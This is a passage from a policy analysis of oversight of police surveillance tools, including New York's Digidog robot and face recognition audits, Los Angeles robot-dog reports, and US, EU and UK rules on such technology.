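The police department rejected two of the auditors' recommendations. The first was to track how it used each tool, to check that officers followed the published policy and that the tool's use left no protected group worse off. The second was to describe how each tool itself might affect different groups, since the law required the department to assess only the effects of the written policy. The inspector general's published list of responses doesn't include the department's reasons for refusing. The auditors had conceded that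 the law required neither step.

In February 2025 New York City's investigation commissioner, Jocelyn Strauber, repeated the Digidog findings to the council, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Findings on DigiDog and other surveillance technologies from 2023 report*. Two months later the council changed the law. *To amend the administrative code of the city of New York* (New York City Council, 2025) requires separate policies for tools that differ in function, such as cameras attached to autonomous robots. Police must name each product and its manufacturer, search for known physical hazards, including manufacturers' warnings, and name the outside agencies that receive data. They must also log each time they give data to US immigration authorities, except in some joint criminal investigations.

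A related measure requires police to report twice a year on the tools they acquire or retire, and another requires twice-yearly audits of their face recognition, according to New York City Council's *City Council Passes Expanded POST Act Legislative Package* (2025). Some advocates had urged the council to vote on each policy and to add a way of enforcing the law, but the amended law includes neither provision.

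The police published a separate policy for tactical robots on February 4, 2026, almost exactly at the end of the 270 days the law allowed. It covers Digidog and includes the weapons ban and many of the manual's warnings. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026), the latest annual report, counts five of the seven recommendations as fully implemented. The police had rejected one of these five, to describe each tool's effects on different groups, but the law now requires it. The recommendation on the K5 no longer applies because the police no longer have the robot. The police still refuse to track how they use their tools.

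The law seems to have achieved more than the audits did alone. The police rejected 14 of the 15 recommendations from a 2022 audit. By early 2026 they had fully implemented six of the 15, and the inspector general attributes much of the change to policies the police rewrote under the new law. They had also become more cooperative by then, accepting all ten recommendations from a December 2024 audit of their drones. But without the audits, the council might not have known which loopholes to close.

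The new robot policy still has gaps. It mentions gas and radiation sensors but not the laser scanner that maps rooms, an omission the 2024 audit had criticized. The NYPD's only statement on unequal effects is that it "does not believe" the robots affect any protected group unfairly. The department logs the date, place and purpose of every deployment, so it could publish the neighborhoods where it uses the robots. Five deployments would be too few to show a pattern, but the department also refuses to track its use of face recognition, which is far more frequent.

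The newest audit, released on November 17, 2026, found that police largely comply with the disclosure law but have gaps in training, oversight and record keeping for face recognition, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. Publishing a policy therefore does not ensure that police use the technology properly. The Legal Aid Society told the city that it had seen seven wrongful arrests involving the technology in five years, including that of Trevis Williams. The total could be higher, since these are only the cases seen by one organization of defense lawyers. The police say they are reviewing the report.

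### What the Los Angeles log adds

Los Angeles publishes details about its robot dog deployments that New York does not. Its report for July 2024 to June 2025 describes all four deployments, with the date, the reason for using the robot and the senior officers who approved it. It also discloses problems, including a gripper camera that failed and an operator who didn't record. New Yorkers know that police and firefighters had used Digidog five times by May 2024 only because the inspector general asked.

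However, the Los Angeles report leaves out information the council would need to judge the robot. It doesn't list requests that commanders turned down, so readers can't tell whether the approval step ever stops a deployment. It also omits complaints, repair costs and hours of use. The department that wants to keep the robot wrote the report, although the civilian commission approved it.

In September 2024 the council replaced the quarterly reports with "bi-annual" ones. The next year's document covered all four quarters. The LAPD titled it a yearly report but sent it on as the bi-annual one, and it went to the council on October 3, 2025, 13 months after the first deployment it covered. If police sent nothing in between, the council waited about nine months on average to learn of each use. If each report still took three months to prepare, the average wait would have been about four months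 with quarterly reports and about six with twice-yearly ones.

A delay of a few months usually does little harm when a robot is used four times a year, and a quarterly report might contain one entry or none. But the delay would matter a lot if, for example, the robot injured a resident just before a vote on buying another. The council also saved the police little work, because the order that set up the program already required a quarterly report to the bureau's commander. A better arrangement would be a yearly report plus a notice within a few days of any injury, complaint or breach of policy.

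### When someone else pays

With a gift or grant, a police department may not need the usual budget vote. Aronczyk (2026) reported in *A look at how the NYPD built its surveillance system* that New York's police paid for and adopted surveillance systems without the public oversight that cities usually require.

Donated equipment can still face scrutiny. The robot in Los Angeles came from a police charity, but the council had to vote to accept it, which let members attach the reporting condition. California's law also makes scrutiny harder to avoid by requiring approval before police apply for a grant or accept donated equipment.

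A federal grant paid for Seattle's $360,000 Spot robot dog, but the city council still had to approve the purchase, and did so after a privacy and security review.

The police have not yet disclosed how often they have used the robot, and they plan to buy a second one. Before approving it, the council could ask for a log of the first robot's deployments that notes when one of the squad's five older robots would have been enough. Wichita's council made a similar demand when it approved its robot.

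### National and European rules

No US federal law specifically governs how city police use robot dogs, gun detectors or face recognition. Federal agencies affect these tools indirectly, through the FCC's ban on new foreign robots and the FTC's action against misleading advertising. The Constitution limits searches, stops and force, but courts usually apply it after something has gone wrong. This leaves most regulation to states and cities. Since October 2024, Maryland has barred police from arresting someone based only on a face match. A similar rule for gun alerts might have helped the students at Kenwood High School, although police could have cited the principal's report as a second source.

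The European Union restricts live face recognition much more tightly. Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has forbidden police to use it in public places except to find missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking; to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must also pass its own law to allow these uses, and a court or an independent authority must approve each one. In an urgent case, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. London police also use their cameras to look for people they only want to check on, which would probably break these rules.

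The AI Act also classes some police systems as high-risk, including face searches of stored images. Developers must test them for accuracy and design them so that a person can oversee them. Police must assign trained people to oversee the systems and must keep their logs. Two qualified people must separately confirm a face match before anyone acts on it, although a country can exempt its police if it considers this disproportionate. This rule strengthens human review, but the second person judges the same photo and adds no new evidence.

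These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for police systems. Even once they apply, the public will see little, because police enter their high-risk systems in a part of the EU's database that only regulators can read. The list of high-risk police uses also does not clearly include gun-detection software, so a weapon detector on a robot dog might not be covered.

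Britain has no law specifically for police face recognition. Forces rely on their general powers and on data protection, human rights and equality law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The Metropolitan Police's court victory over Shaun Thompson suggests that a force can fix this by writing clearer rules for itself. In December 2025 the government opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework. Until Parliament legislates, police can change most of these rules without a vote.

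### Would stronger rules help suspects or slow police down?

Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari want lawmakers to regulate police robots instead of leaving the rules to departments and manufacturers. New York's experience supports their position, since police there carried out some reforms only once the law required it. Opponents usually argue that disclosure helps suspects and that requiring approval delays useful tools.

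Disclosure can sometimes help suspects. A school attacker could benefit from a list of which corridors have gun-detecting cameras, and a robber from a map of number-plate readers. A robot dog's general abilities are less sensitive, since the manufacturer advertises them, and a log published months after a standoff can't help the suspect during it. New York's amended law allows police to withhold a product's name if publishing it would endanger people or an investigation. They must publicly explain why, and they can't withhold the name from the investigation commissioner, who can announce that they withheld it improperly.

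Some disclosures could even help the police. Someone who remembers the Dallas bombing may be more willing to let a robot bring him a phone if he has read that the city forbids weapons on it. This is speculative, but the New York police may have hurt their own interests by keeping their weapons ban in an internal guide.

The objection about delay looks weak in the case of Digidog. New York's purchase records date from January 18, 2023. If police had posted a draft policy that day, the 90 days would have ended on April 18, a week after they announced the robot. Even if they had posted it on the day of the announcement, they could have used the robot from July 10, and their only deployment that year was in July. Following the stricter reading of the law would have delayed them by at most a few days.

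The New York police showed they could follow the full disclosure procedure in 2024, when Mayor Eric Adams announced a trial of weapon scanners in the subway. They posted a draft policy and took comments before starting the trial that summer. The comment period doesn't appear to have improved their reporting of the results, since they released only a brief statement after repeated requests.

A waiting period could do more harm in an emergency, for example if a neighboring city offered a robot to search a collapsed building. Lawmakers could let police use a tool without prior notice when lives are at risk, as long as police disclose the use within a few days and stop if the council objects. The law would need to define emergencies narrowly, because police describe nearly all tactical robot deployments as emergencies.

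A more serious worry is that disclosure becomes routine and nobody reads or checks the documents. New York's police copied the same safety sentence into most of their 36 policies. That sentence still covered the robot dog until February 2026, when police rewrote their policies under the amended law, nearly two years after the inspector general had compared it with the manual. Longer policies wouldn't solve this, but police could publish the log they already keep, without officers' names or exact addresses. An auditor could then check a few randomly chosen deployments against the body-camera footage. Los Angeles described four deployments in four pages, so the extra paperwork for a robot dog would be small. Checking every face search would take far more work, so an auditor would have to rely on a sample.
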